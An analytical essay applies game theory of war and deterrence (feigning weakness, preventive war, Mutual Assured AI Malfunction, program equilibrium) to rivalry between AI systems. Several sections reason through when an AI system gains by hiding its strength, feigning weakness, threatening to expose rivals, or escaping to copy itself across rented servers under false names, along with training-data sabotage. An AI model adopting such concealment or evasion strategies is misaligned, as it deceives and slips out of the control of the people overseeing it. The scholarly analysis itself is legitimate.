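In the opening example, B's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.4 if A finds the flaw. Suppose A has a 20% chance of finding it after seeing the file. B's chance of winning is then 0.64 on average. If they bargain before either knows whether A will succeed, and split the savings from peace evenly, B gets 0.64, which is better than the 0.6 it would get by fighting in secret. If A's chance of finding the flaw were above one in three, B would do better to leave no file.

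Green and Long think the United States managed something like this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that the aircraft were hard to detect, but reportedly fed them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had a system to counter stealth. A state can also show what it knows without revealing how it found out, as the United States did in 1961 when it disclosed the weakness of the Soviet missile force.

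Partial disclosure can also mislead a rival into wasting money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can provoke competitors into paying for defenses against a capability they only partly understand. If A responded to the file by rewriting all its software, B would have weakened A without attacking it, although A might also repair the real flaw.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, generally approves of Green and Long's argument but adds a practical objection to complete secrecy. A weapon may work badly or fail if nobody has practiced with it under realistic conditions. B could practice on its own copy of A's software if A uses a common product. If A wrote the software itself, B could practice only on A's servers, where A might notice.

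Holmes also warns that looks can mislead. Soviet warships of the late Cold War looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships hid better weapons inside their hulls. An AI system with a huge data center might impress its rivals more than a smaller system that could break into all of their servers.

### Pretending to be weak

A strong rival can go beyond silence and pretend to be weak. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) starts from a puzzle about the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to stop American-led United Nations forces from taking over North Korea. It secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers there, with orders to stand still whenever an aircraft appeared. American commanders estimated their number at no more than about 70,000. On November 24 the Americans launched an offensive meant to end the war, and a Chinese counterattack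 defeated it.

China might have prevented the offensive by showing its army. But American aircraft could then have attacked the troops on the road, and the United States might have sent more forces. Slantchev concludes that a strong side wants its opponent to think it is strong while they bargain, but weak if they go to war.

In Slantchev's model, the side with private information makes a demand, and the other can accept it, fight at once, or spend resources preparing and then fight. Here are some invented numbers that satisfy the model's assumptions.

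| | B's chance of winning if A is unprepared | B's chance if A prepares |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong B** | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **Weak B** | 0.3 | 0.2 |

War subtracts 0.1 from each side's payoff, and preparing subtracts another 0.2 from A's. If the two are going to fight, A should prepare only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be strong. Suppose A initially puts the chance at 60%.

In the equilibrium Slantchev describes, a weak B demands 0.6, and A accepts. A strong B demands 0.7 a third of the time. Only a strong B would demand that much, so A prepares and fights in a quarter of these cases. The other two-thirds of the time, a strong B pretends to be weak by demanding 0.6. Both demands are worth 0.6 on average to a strong B. When A hears the smaller demand, its estimate that B is strong falls only from 60% to 50%, so a small demand is poor evidence that B is weak.

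In this example, pretending to be weak leads to a peaceful deal. The pretense becomes more dangerous when a strong B would get less from the modest demand than from fighting a prepared A. B then makes that demand only if A might refuse it and fight unprepared, which Slantchev interprets as luring A into war.

A bigger advantage from surprise makes feints rarer, because the opponent becomes more careful. If a strong B's chance of beating an unprepared A rises from 0.7 to 0.8, A prepares whenever it thinks the chance that B is strong is above one-third. A strong B then pretends to be weak only a third of the time. This result depends on A understanding how much surprise could hurt its chances. An AI system that had never considered the possibility of a hidden flaw wouldn't take this precaution.

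### Doubt as a deterrent

Weak systems can benefit from secrecy too. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power deciding whether to attack a small one. The small power may have tried to acquire advanced weapons, and it can admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, or refuse them. Some leaders of the big power would attack in any case, some never would, and opportunists want to attack only if the small power is unarmed.

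Suppose an opportunist would gain 2 by attacking an unarmed rival and lose 3 by attacking an armed one. It should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to be armed. An unarmed rival is therefore safe from this opportunist if it seems 50% likely to be armed.

According to the unravelling argument, an armed country should want to prove that it is armed, which would expose all the others as unarmed. This doesn't happen in one equilibrium of Baliga and Sjöström's model, because the big power also worries that the small one might share its weapons with terrorists. If the small power reveals that it is armed, the big power may conclude that it is the dangerous kind and attack it. Armed and unarmed countries therefore both refuse inspections.

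Inspections can even encourage a country to arm. In the cases Baliga and Sjöström focus on, a small power that can't hide its weakness always tries to acquire weapons. If weapons are expensive enough and it can keep the big power unsure whether it is armed, it tries less often. Every kind of leader in the big power may then be better off without inspections. But some opportunists will attack an armed country by mistake, which can leave the small power worse off. If weapons are cheap, the small power will probably try to get them anyway, so opportunists prefer to know whether it has them. AI systems may be closer to this case if B can become strong overnight by renting servers.

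Iraq before 2003 is the best-known case of such doubt. It had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s. According to a study that Baliga and Sjöström quote, Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that the weapons were gone but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

If Saddam Hussein hoped to deter the United States, he failed. Debs and Monteiro argue that it invaded in March 2003 mainly to stop Iraq's suspected pursuit of nuclear weapons. On that account, doubt about Iraq's weapons program helped cause a preventive attack. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with two adversaries, one that would attack if the country were weak and another that would attack if it were becoming strong. Ambiguity can be an equilibrium in this model, depending on how aggressive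 the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. Iraq may have faced both dangers, the first from Iran and the second from the United States.

Deterrence may not have been Saddam's main reason. Inspectors in the 1990s were investigating the security services that protected him, which gave him another motive to obstruct them. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their own subordinates, and that sanctions were likely to stay in place whether Iraq revealed more or kept denying. She explained in a talk that by 2002, new admissions of past deception would have strengthened the case for war. An AI system that had hidden its strength for years could face the same difficulty, since revealing that strength would prove it had been lying.

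### Threatening to expose a rival

Liu's novel ends with a different kind of deterrence. The Trisolarans, a more advanced civilization, are coming to conquer Earth. Luo Ji has broadcast the location of a distant star, and somebody has destroyed it. He threatens to broadcast the location of the Trisolarans' home world too, using a trigger that will go off if he dies, and they give in. Navarro and Pereau include a deterrence game among the games they find in the trilogy.

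Luo Ji avoids the usual trade-off. He has shown what a broadcast does by using it on a star neither side needs, and the Trisolarans can't move their planet after they hear the threat. AI systems on Earth can move, so if B proves that it knows where A's copies are by sending A the full list, A will move them and make the list useless. B could instead send three addresses and say it has the rest. A would then have to move every copy to be safe, and moving them might attract attention.

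Exposing A would also endanger B. Luo Ji's broadcast would have revealed Earth's location too, and investigators who came for A might also find B. B's threat is believable if A is about to destroy it, because B would then have little to lose. It is much less believable if A has taken five of B's hundred servers. A trigger like the message B must cancel every morning makes the threat more believable, but it can misfire. If B has a one in a thousand chance of failing to cancel the message each morning, it has a 31% chance of accidentally exposing A within a year.

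### When hiding pays for an AI system

An AI system has most reason to hide a capability when it has no substitute for that capability, its rival could quickly counter it, and war is likely whatever the system does. One of Dam's hostiles, for example, might attack even if it expected heavy losses, so the system would gain little by trying to deter it. Showing a capability makes more sense against a rival that would rather avoid a war with heavy losses, especially if the capability is hard to counter, such as the number of copies the system has.

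Software probably makes hiding more attractive than it was for Cold War governments. The Soviets had great difficulty building quiet submarines, but an AI system might fix a flaw the same afternoon it learns of it. But if A is likely to find the flaw by itself within a month, B loses less by revealing the flaw now. B may also be tempted to attack before the month is over.

The main objection to hiding a capability is that the system loses trade and allies. Holmes points out that countries tend to side with likely winners, so a display of strength can attract partners as well as deter enemies. In the opening example, B gets 0.6 by keeping the flaw secret and 0.3 by showing it. Disclosure would therefore be worthwhile only if it brought B trade and alliances worth more than 0.3, almost a third of everything in dispute.

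Secrecy can also make it harder for allies to work together. Long notes that military planning becomes difficult when only some allies know what a weapon can do. Green and Long describe a similar problem inside the US government, where participants in war games had to take secret capabilities on trust. One participant called these capabilities "magic pixie dust." B might keep the flaw secret from most of its own copies in case A captured one. The copies that negotiated with A might then accept a bad deal because they didn't know how strong B was.

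But B could sell computing power openly and form alliances while keeping only one software flaw secret. The objection is much stronger against a system that hides its existence, because nobody can trade with it or defend it. Even then, the loss depends on what the system could have gained in the open. A government's AI system could lose a lot by hiding, whereas an escaped system that the authorities would shut down as soon as they found it has much less legitimate trade to lose.

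## Attacking a weaker rival before it grows

A and B could go to war even if neither had anything to hide. Suppose both know that B is weak today and will soon be much stronger. To avoid an attack, B offers A a generous permanent share of the servers. But A knows that once B has grown, B will gain by taking most of that share back, so A may still attack while B is weak. This is a commitment problem, the other of Fearon's two explanations for war.

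### The peace that A fears

Suppose there are two periods, and control of the servers is worth 1 in each. If A attacks now, the winner of the war controls the servers in both periods. A wins with probability 0.9, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, so A's expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6.

If A waits, B can give it at most everything in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, A could win a war with probability *p*. B is now strong enough to make the demands, and it needs to leave A only what A could get by fighting, *p* − 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *p* − 0.2 to A, which is less than 1.6 if

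*p* < 0.8.

If B's growth will cut *p* to 0.3, peace is worth only 1.1 to A, so A attacks. B then expects to get nothing, because its 10% chance of winning only covers the cost of the war. Both would prefer to war a deal that gave A 1.7 over the two periods and B 0.3. But that deal would give A 0.7 in the second period, when A could get only 0.1 by fighting, so B would gain 0.6 by breaking the deal.

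Fearon stresses that a declining state such as A fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival B is stronger, rather than a later attack. In 1914, German leaders expected a stronger Russia to pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which could destabilize Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with more once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

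Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculates the most that a growing rival can credibly promise. It can give up everything now, and later everything except what it could get by fighting. War is unavoidable if even that is worth less to the other side than an attack. Put generally, war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus left after each side receives what it could get by fighting. In the example, war is unavoidable when *p* will fall below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the outcome depends on how much B will let A have of the savings from peace.

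Powell shows that an advantage from striking first creates the same problem. If A chooses to talk, B gets the chance to strike first, which shifts power toward B. Suppose that whichever system strikes first has a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 1, and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Each then needs at least 0.6 of the prize to stay peaceful, and no division can give both that much. Fearon doubts that real advantages have often been so large. He found no leaders, even in 1914, who reasoned that one side would attack whatever the two sides agreed.

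A concession can also shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because Finnish leaders thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. According to Powell, if fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake, war is certain only when a single concession raises the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Giving up one server out of a hundred would rarely shift power that much, but giving up the password to all the backups might.

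### Attacking on suspicion

Now suppose A doesn't know whether B will grow. B will either cut *p* to 0.3 or not grow at all, and A will find out only in the second period. Without growth, *p* stays at 0.9 and peace is worth 1.7 to A. With growth, it is worth 1.1. If *g* is the probability of growth, A attacks when

1.7 − 0.6*g* < 1.6,

which means that *g* must be above 1/6. A would attack a rival that it thought 80% likely to stay weak.

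That threshold is low partly because B is expected to take all the savings from peace later. The table shows what happens if B leaves A more.

| What A gets in the second period | A attacks if it is sure *p* will fall below | A attacks on suspicion if the chance of growth is above |
|---|---|---|
| Only what it could get by fighting | 0.8 | 17% |
| That plus half the savings from peace | 0.6 | 50% |
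| Everything except what B could get by fighting | 0.4 | 80% |

A more destructive war wouldn't change the first row, because it would reduce what A gets by attacking now and what A can demand later by the same amount.

So far, B has had no choice about whether it grows. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in its military. If rivals can see that decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If they can't, the state may try to become strong before anyone notices. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

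Suppose that B in the example chooses whether to grow, and that growing reduces its payoff by 0.3. If A can see the choice, it attacks any B that grows, so B stays weak and gets a payoff of 0.3. If A can't see the choice, B would grow if it expected to be left alone, and A would attack if it expected B to grow. In equilibrium, B grows one time in six and A attacks half the time, so five out of six attacks hit a rival that had stayed weak. If growing reduced B's payoff by only 0.06, A would attack nine times out of ten.

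Uncertainty about whether a rival will grow can also prevent a war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but that models in which states foresee the shifts predict too many wars. In the example, A attacks if it is sure that B will grow and waits if it thinks the chance is 10%. Secrecy is most dangerous when growth takes few enough resources to tempt B, because A then has good reason to suspect that B is growing.

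### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence between states on preventive attack. They predict that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after being attacked. Rivals would have a reason to act because a state that controlled a superintelligence could dominate them, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone.

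Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to start with spying and covert sabotage. Hackers or insiders might tamper with the training data so that the finished model performs poorly, as the computer worm Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. If that failed, rivals could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes and threats against other targets would come last.

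The case for stability depends on data centers being hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Burying it could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. It would take only one worried rival to disable the project. A state that understands this has little to gain from racing, so the standoff doesn't require lengthy treaty negotiations.

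"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states maintain deterrence by making clear which kinds of sabotage they would use and in what order, building large data centers far from cities, and helping rivals tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is close to the case in which Debs and Monteiro expect peace, since rivals can see the investment and stop it. It is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, notes that the main threat in MAIM is sabotage beforehand, whereas mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation afterward. A nuclear power can wait to respond until it has been hit, but under MAIM a state that notices too late may have lost its chance.

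Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
- If so, China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

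Multiplying Delaney's personal estimates for these claims gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development as predicted. The estimates also imply about a 17% chance that China acts and the United States doesn't back down. The claims affect one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate.

Delaney first doubts the first claim, because even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon that could be used in retaliation. China might also expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. If it did want to intervene, it would have no obvious moment to do so, because the United States could enlarge its training runs gradually. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter, and that small acts of sabotage could show what China will not tolerate.

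The third claim may not hold, because the United States might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff or keep working in hardened or scattered data centers. But Delaney notes that computing power is still very centralized, and that China could catch up in the time it took to move it.

Delaney also distinguishes predicting MAIM from recommending it. Someone could expect it to happen and still think the risk of nuclear war makes it a bad plan.

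### Mistaking a cloud service for a superintelligence

If a state can't tell how close its rival is to superintelligence, it may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service.

The commentary argues that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with R1, a model it built for much less than leading American models cost. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for a rival to confirm it, and the work could be spread across many laboratories. More spying would help, but it could provoke the other side, especially since a spy who learns how advanced a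 project is may also learn how to copy it.

A modest error rate in monitoring can be enough to start a war. Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is growing dangerously. A's monitoring raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous rivals and 20% of harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that B is dangerous is about 19%, just above the one-in-six threshold for attacking. A therefore attacks, even though about four out of five alarms are false.

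Nuclear weapons were easier to observe than advanced AI. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, recalls how American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive samples after the Soviet Union secretly tested an atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. Some senior American officials still didn't believe at first that the test had happened. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters for the first superintelligence, and thinks people may take time to recognize it.

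Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem and propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. Such inspections might also help an attacker. Without inspections, MAIM is most plausible for projects that need enormous data centers, and less plausible for a breakthrough that needs only a better algorithm.

### Reassuring a rival that expects to fall behind

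Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop any state from pulling far ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could lower the risk of preventive war if it did pull ahead. The paper proposes convincing other states that the United States wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could.

A state's good behavior now is weak evidence that it will behave well later. A state that is peaceful while others can punish it may act differently when they can't, which the paper calls the power shift problem. Its leaders or their aims may also change, which the paper calls the type shift problem.

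Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't work either. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from not being attacked before it becomes dominant, so it would be willing to spend at least as much. A public promise is a little better because breaking it would damage the state's reputation. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state might not care what others thought.

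A more speculative proposal is to put something valuable under another country's control. The United States could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Losing the chips would have to hurt the United States more than breaking the promise would benefit it. But if powerful AI made the United States far richer, the chips might be worth little to it, and it might be able to take them back by force.

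The United States could also try to build AI systems that can't help it dominate other states, or that refuse to. Rivals would then have to be sure that the country had no secret systems without this limit, and that each system would pass the limit on to any successor it helped create.

*Demonstrating Restraint* concludes that reassurance is difficult if the United States is certain to gain overwhelming power, but more feasible if its adversaries are unsure. The example supports this. Suppose that B, if restrained, would still give A 0.7 in the second period after growing. If growth is certain, A holds back only if it thinks B is at least 83% likely to show restraint. If the chance of growth is 30%, the threshold falls to 44%. Imperfect promises could therefore prevent some wars, but some attempts at reassurance could backfire. New rules for AI weapons, for instance, might lead a rival to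 think such weapons were close.

### China, Iraq and Iran

In the early 1960s, as China worked toward its first nuclear weapon, the United States had to decide whether to attack a weaker rival before it grew stronger. The National Security Archive (2001), a group that publishes declassified records, reported that President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the program's facilities or sending covert paramilitary teams. American officials also discussed preventive action with Taiwan. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes a June 1963 diary entry by Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, that mentions an "accidental drop" on the Chinese facilities. Historians disagree about how seriously Kennedy wanted a strike.

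A State Department study weakened the case for a strike on China. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), the study concluded that existing policies, based on nuclear deterrence, needed no change. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff told Bundy, the national security adviser, that if this was right, the US had less incentive to strike. In the example's terms, the study suggested that China's growth wouldn't reduce *p* enough to justify a war. Military planning continued elsewhere in the government, so The Diplomat's title may give the study too much credit.

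China tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964. The United States didn't attack, but it had to keep watching the program. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes the Kennedy administration's intelligence effort as huge. The case shows that a state can expect a rival to acquire a powerful weapon and still decide against preventive war.

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981. According to Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (2024), Iraq's program was civilian at the time and far from able to produce a weapon. The attack made Iraq more determined to get one, and Iraq moved the work to better-hidden sites. Details of the secret program became known only after the 1991 Gulf War.

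*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) uses new Iraqi sources to show that the attack on the Osirak reactor had mixed effects: it set off a covert weapons program that hadn't existed before, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon ten years later. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the attack delayed Iraq's program much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a bomb. In a policy brief quoted on the blog Duck of Minerva, he concludes that preventive attacks of this kind "generally fail."

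*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, argues instead that the strike on Osirak and a later one on a Syrian reactor caused significantly longer delays than technical problems alone would have. But it also says that Israel's enemies learned from both strikes and made later targets harder to attack.

Braut-Hegghammer's account is a serious problem for the opening example, in which a war settles everything. Suppose instead that a limited strike costs A 0.2 and only reduces the chance that B grows. If the strike always stops growth, it is worthwhile when the chance that B would grow without it is above one in three. If it works half the time, that chance must be above two in three. If it also has a one in four chance of pushing a rival that would have stayed weak into growing, as happened in Iraq, the threshold rises to 78%.

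In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program, and the United States joined in with air strikes. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, warned during the fighting that the attack might make an Iranian bomb inevitable. This prediction is weaker evidence than the Iraqi records. The attack affected secrecy sooner. In July, Iran suspended its cooperation with international nuclear inspectors, so Israel and the United States had to rely more on their own intelligence to judge what was left of the program.

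### When the growing rival is software

These governments attacked, or considered attacking, buildings they could find. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, imagine an escaped AI system copying itself into scattered data centers. If B did this, A would have to remove nearly all its copies to end the threat. Otherwise, the result would resemble Osirak, with the surviving copies better hidden and more determined to grow. A would then need to be much surer that B was growing before a strike made sense.

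A would also find it harder to be sure about B, which can rent servers under false names and grow for little money. In the example, suspicion causes the most attacks under these conditions.

If A does not strike B, it may have to guard against B indefinitely. Powell shows that a state may prefer war when defending itself permanently would take more resources than trying to remove the threat. The same reasoning could apply to an AI system that uses much of its computing power to watch for intruders.

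Two AI systems could bargain every day, which would make a deal easier to reach. Powell's condition concerns the shift in power between one bargain and the next. With daily bargaining, steady growth would change the balance of power little between bargains, though a sudden breakthrough could still change it a lot.

A growing AI system could also give its rival some of its new strength. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain from doing this if it prevents an attack, and that European powers sometimes let rivals make compensating gains for the same reason. Computing power is much easier to transfer than territory. Suppose A has 90 servers and B has 10, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. B could give A four of every five servers it adds, and A's chance of winning would never fall below 0.8. But A would need to know how many servers B had really added.

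B might be able to change its own code so that it would keep a promise after it had grown. A could rely on that only if it understood the code, knew that B had no unmodified copies elsewhere, and was confident that B's successors would also keep the promise.

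## Cooperation between AI systems that can read each other's code

If an AI system could read a rival's code and see what the rival was going to do, it wouldn't need to trust the rival's promises. Game theorists have studied this possibility since the 1980s, mostly using programs a few lines long that play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose A and B have agreed to use half of a data center each. Each can cooperate by keeping to its own half, or defect by seizing the other's half. Each cell shows A's payoff first.

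| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This game is harsher than the first strike game between A and B, in which peace was an equilibrium. We assume that they play only once, because a system that loses its half may not survive to punish the other.

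### Programs that recognize their copies

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, lets each player submit a program that reads the other player's program before it acts. Both players could submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Two copies of this program cooperate, and each player gets 3. If B submits a program with any other text, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium between programs that can read one another's code before acting. McAfee and Howard had described similar programs in the 1980s.

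The design is brittle because the two texts must match exactly. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space would make both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. If different companies built A and B, the two systems would first have to agree on the exact text.

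### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, whose choice depends on what the other program does rather than how its code is written. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proof is a formal derivation from the axioms of arithmetic, which can express statements about programs.

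Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves the apparent circularity between two FairBots, each of which must determine what the other will do before it can act. If a formal system can prove the sentence "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", then by this theorem it can also prove X. This is surprising because a consistent system of this kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

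Suppose that A and B each submit a FairBot, perhaps in different programming languages. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate.

1. If there were a proof of X, it would also yield a proof that B's program cooperates. A's program would find that proof and cooperate.
2. The same proof of X would show that A's program cooperates, so B's program would cooperate too.
3. A proof of X would therefore make X true. This follows from the text of the two programs, so the formal system can prove it.
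4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove X.
5. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the axioms are sound. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, scoring 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails that test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

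A real program can't search forever, so it can only look for proofs up to some length. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Two FairBots still cooperate if both search far enough, even if their limits differ.

### Cooperation by simulation

A's program could skip the proofs and simply run B's program to see what it does. But if B's program does the same, it will run A's program, which will run B's again, and neither will ever act. Oesterheld's solution, from *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), is to add a small chance of cooperating without looking:

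*With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do what it does.*

If both players submit this program with ε set to 5%, A's program will probably simulate B's, which will probably simulate A's, and so on. At each level, the program has a 5% chance of cooperating without running a simulation, so the chain stops after 19 simulations on average. The program one level up copies that cooperation, as does each program above it, until the real programs cooperate too. Oesterheld compares the design to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating.

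If B submits a program that always defects, A's program cooperates only 5% of the time. B then gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, which is much less than 3. Lowering ε to 1% cuts B's payoff to 1.04 but lengthens the average chain to 99 simulations. With these payoffs, ε can't be higher than one third, or B could gain by defecting occasionally.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that FairBot and the simulating program also cooperate with each other. The simulating program either cooperates anyway or copies FairBot's move, so FairBot can prove that its own cooperation would lead to cooperation in return. Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with both after a small adjustment. Developers could therefore choose different designs from these three without consulting each other and still end up with systems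 that cooperate. The program that recognizes only exact copies of itself cooperates with none of them.

Simulation is harder with three players. If each program simulates two others and ε is 5%, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the number grows without limit. A program could simulate just one randomly chosen player instead. But if that player defected, the program might be unable to distinguish a betrayal from punishment for a betrayal by the third player. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can.

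All of these programs need the code of every other player. If the list of players isn't fixed, an unseen third system would submit no code, and A and B could cooperate perfectly while the third system prepared to attack them both.

### When a trusting rule leads to war

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that intuition can fail badly with programs like these. It compares two rules, each of which considers proofs only up to a set length. The wary rule, which is FairBot with this limit, is to defect unless there is a proof that the other program will cooperate. The trusting rule is to cooperate unless there is a proof that the other program will defect.

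As we have seen, two wary programs cooperate. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science what two such programs would do, about 95% guessed that they would defect. Two trusting programs defect, for the same reason that two wary ones cooperate. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

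The argument doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it also applies to rivals choosing whether to strike or hold. The table shows what happens if both rivals follow the same rule and can search through proofs that are long enough.

| Rule that both follow | Neither can read the other's code | Both can read the other's code |
|---|---|---|
| Hold unless there is a proof that the other will strike | Both hold | Both strike |
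| Strike unless there is a proof that the other will hold | Both strike | Both hold |

A and B could therefore live in peace for years under the trusting rule, then go to war because they opened their code to each other. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings to consider switching from trusting rules to wary ones beforehand. Switching early would be dangerous for A and B, because a system that adopts the wary rule before it can read its rival's code will strike.

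The length of the search matters too. If its search is limited to ten characters, a trusting program can't even prove that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets nothing. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a wary program would exploit a trusting one, but left this as an open problem.

A cautious system A cooperates only if it can prove that system B will too. If B would cooperate but its code is too complicated for A to prove this, A defects. B therefore has a reason to make its code clear, even if it has no other reason to be open.

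### The advantage of committing first

Code that others can read makes good outcomes possible, but also many others. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others punished it. In the data center example, that minimum is 1 for each player.

Oesterheld gives the example of an equilibrium in which player B always cooperates and player A cooperates only 60% of the time. A gets 3.8 and B gets 1.8. B accepts this because A's program always defects if B submits any other program, which would leave B with at most 1.

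A could demand even more if it committed first. Suppose A publishes a program that cooperates 35% of the time with a rival that always cooperates, and never with any other rival. After reading it, B can get 1.05 by always cooperating or at most 1 by doing anything else, so it always cooperates and A gets 4.30. B would have done better if it couldn't have read A's program, or if it had already committed to refusing such offers. But if both publish this kind of demand without having seen the other's, both defect and each gets 1.

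Committing first can also lead to a fair result. Oesterheld explained to Filan that A could publish a program that runs B's program and copies its choice. B then does best by cooperating, and both get 3. Committing first gives A power over the outcome, and whether B benefits depends on A's goals.

Showing AI systems less of each other's code might help rule out bad equilibria. Oesterheld has studied games in which programs learn only how similar they are to each other. These games have fewer equilibria than games with full access to code, and under some conditions only good ones remain.

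### Revealing a secret on condition

In the games so far, neither player has private information about its own strength, one of Fearon's two causes of war. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies games in which players do. In its main example, a country could prove that its army is strong by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn its weak point. A strong country may therefore refuse and end up at war, so the unravelling argument fails.

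In the earlier bargaining example, a strong B gets 0.6 by fighting, and A would leave it 0.6 if it knew B was strong. Suppose B can prove its strength only by opening its records, which also show where it keeps its backups. If an attack on the backups would reduce B's payoff by 0.2, B does better by keeping quiet, as it did when proof would have let A repair a flaw.

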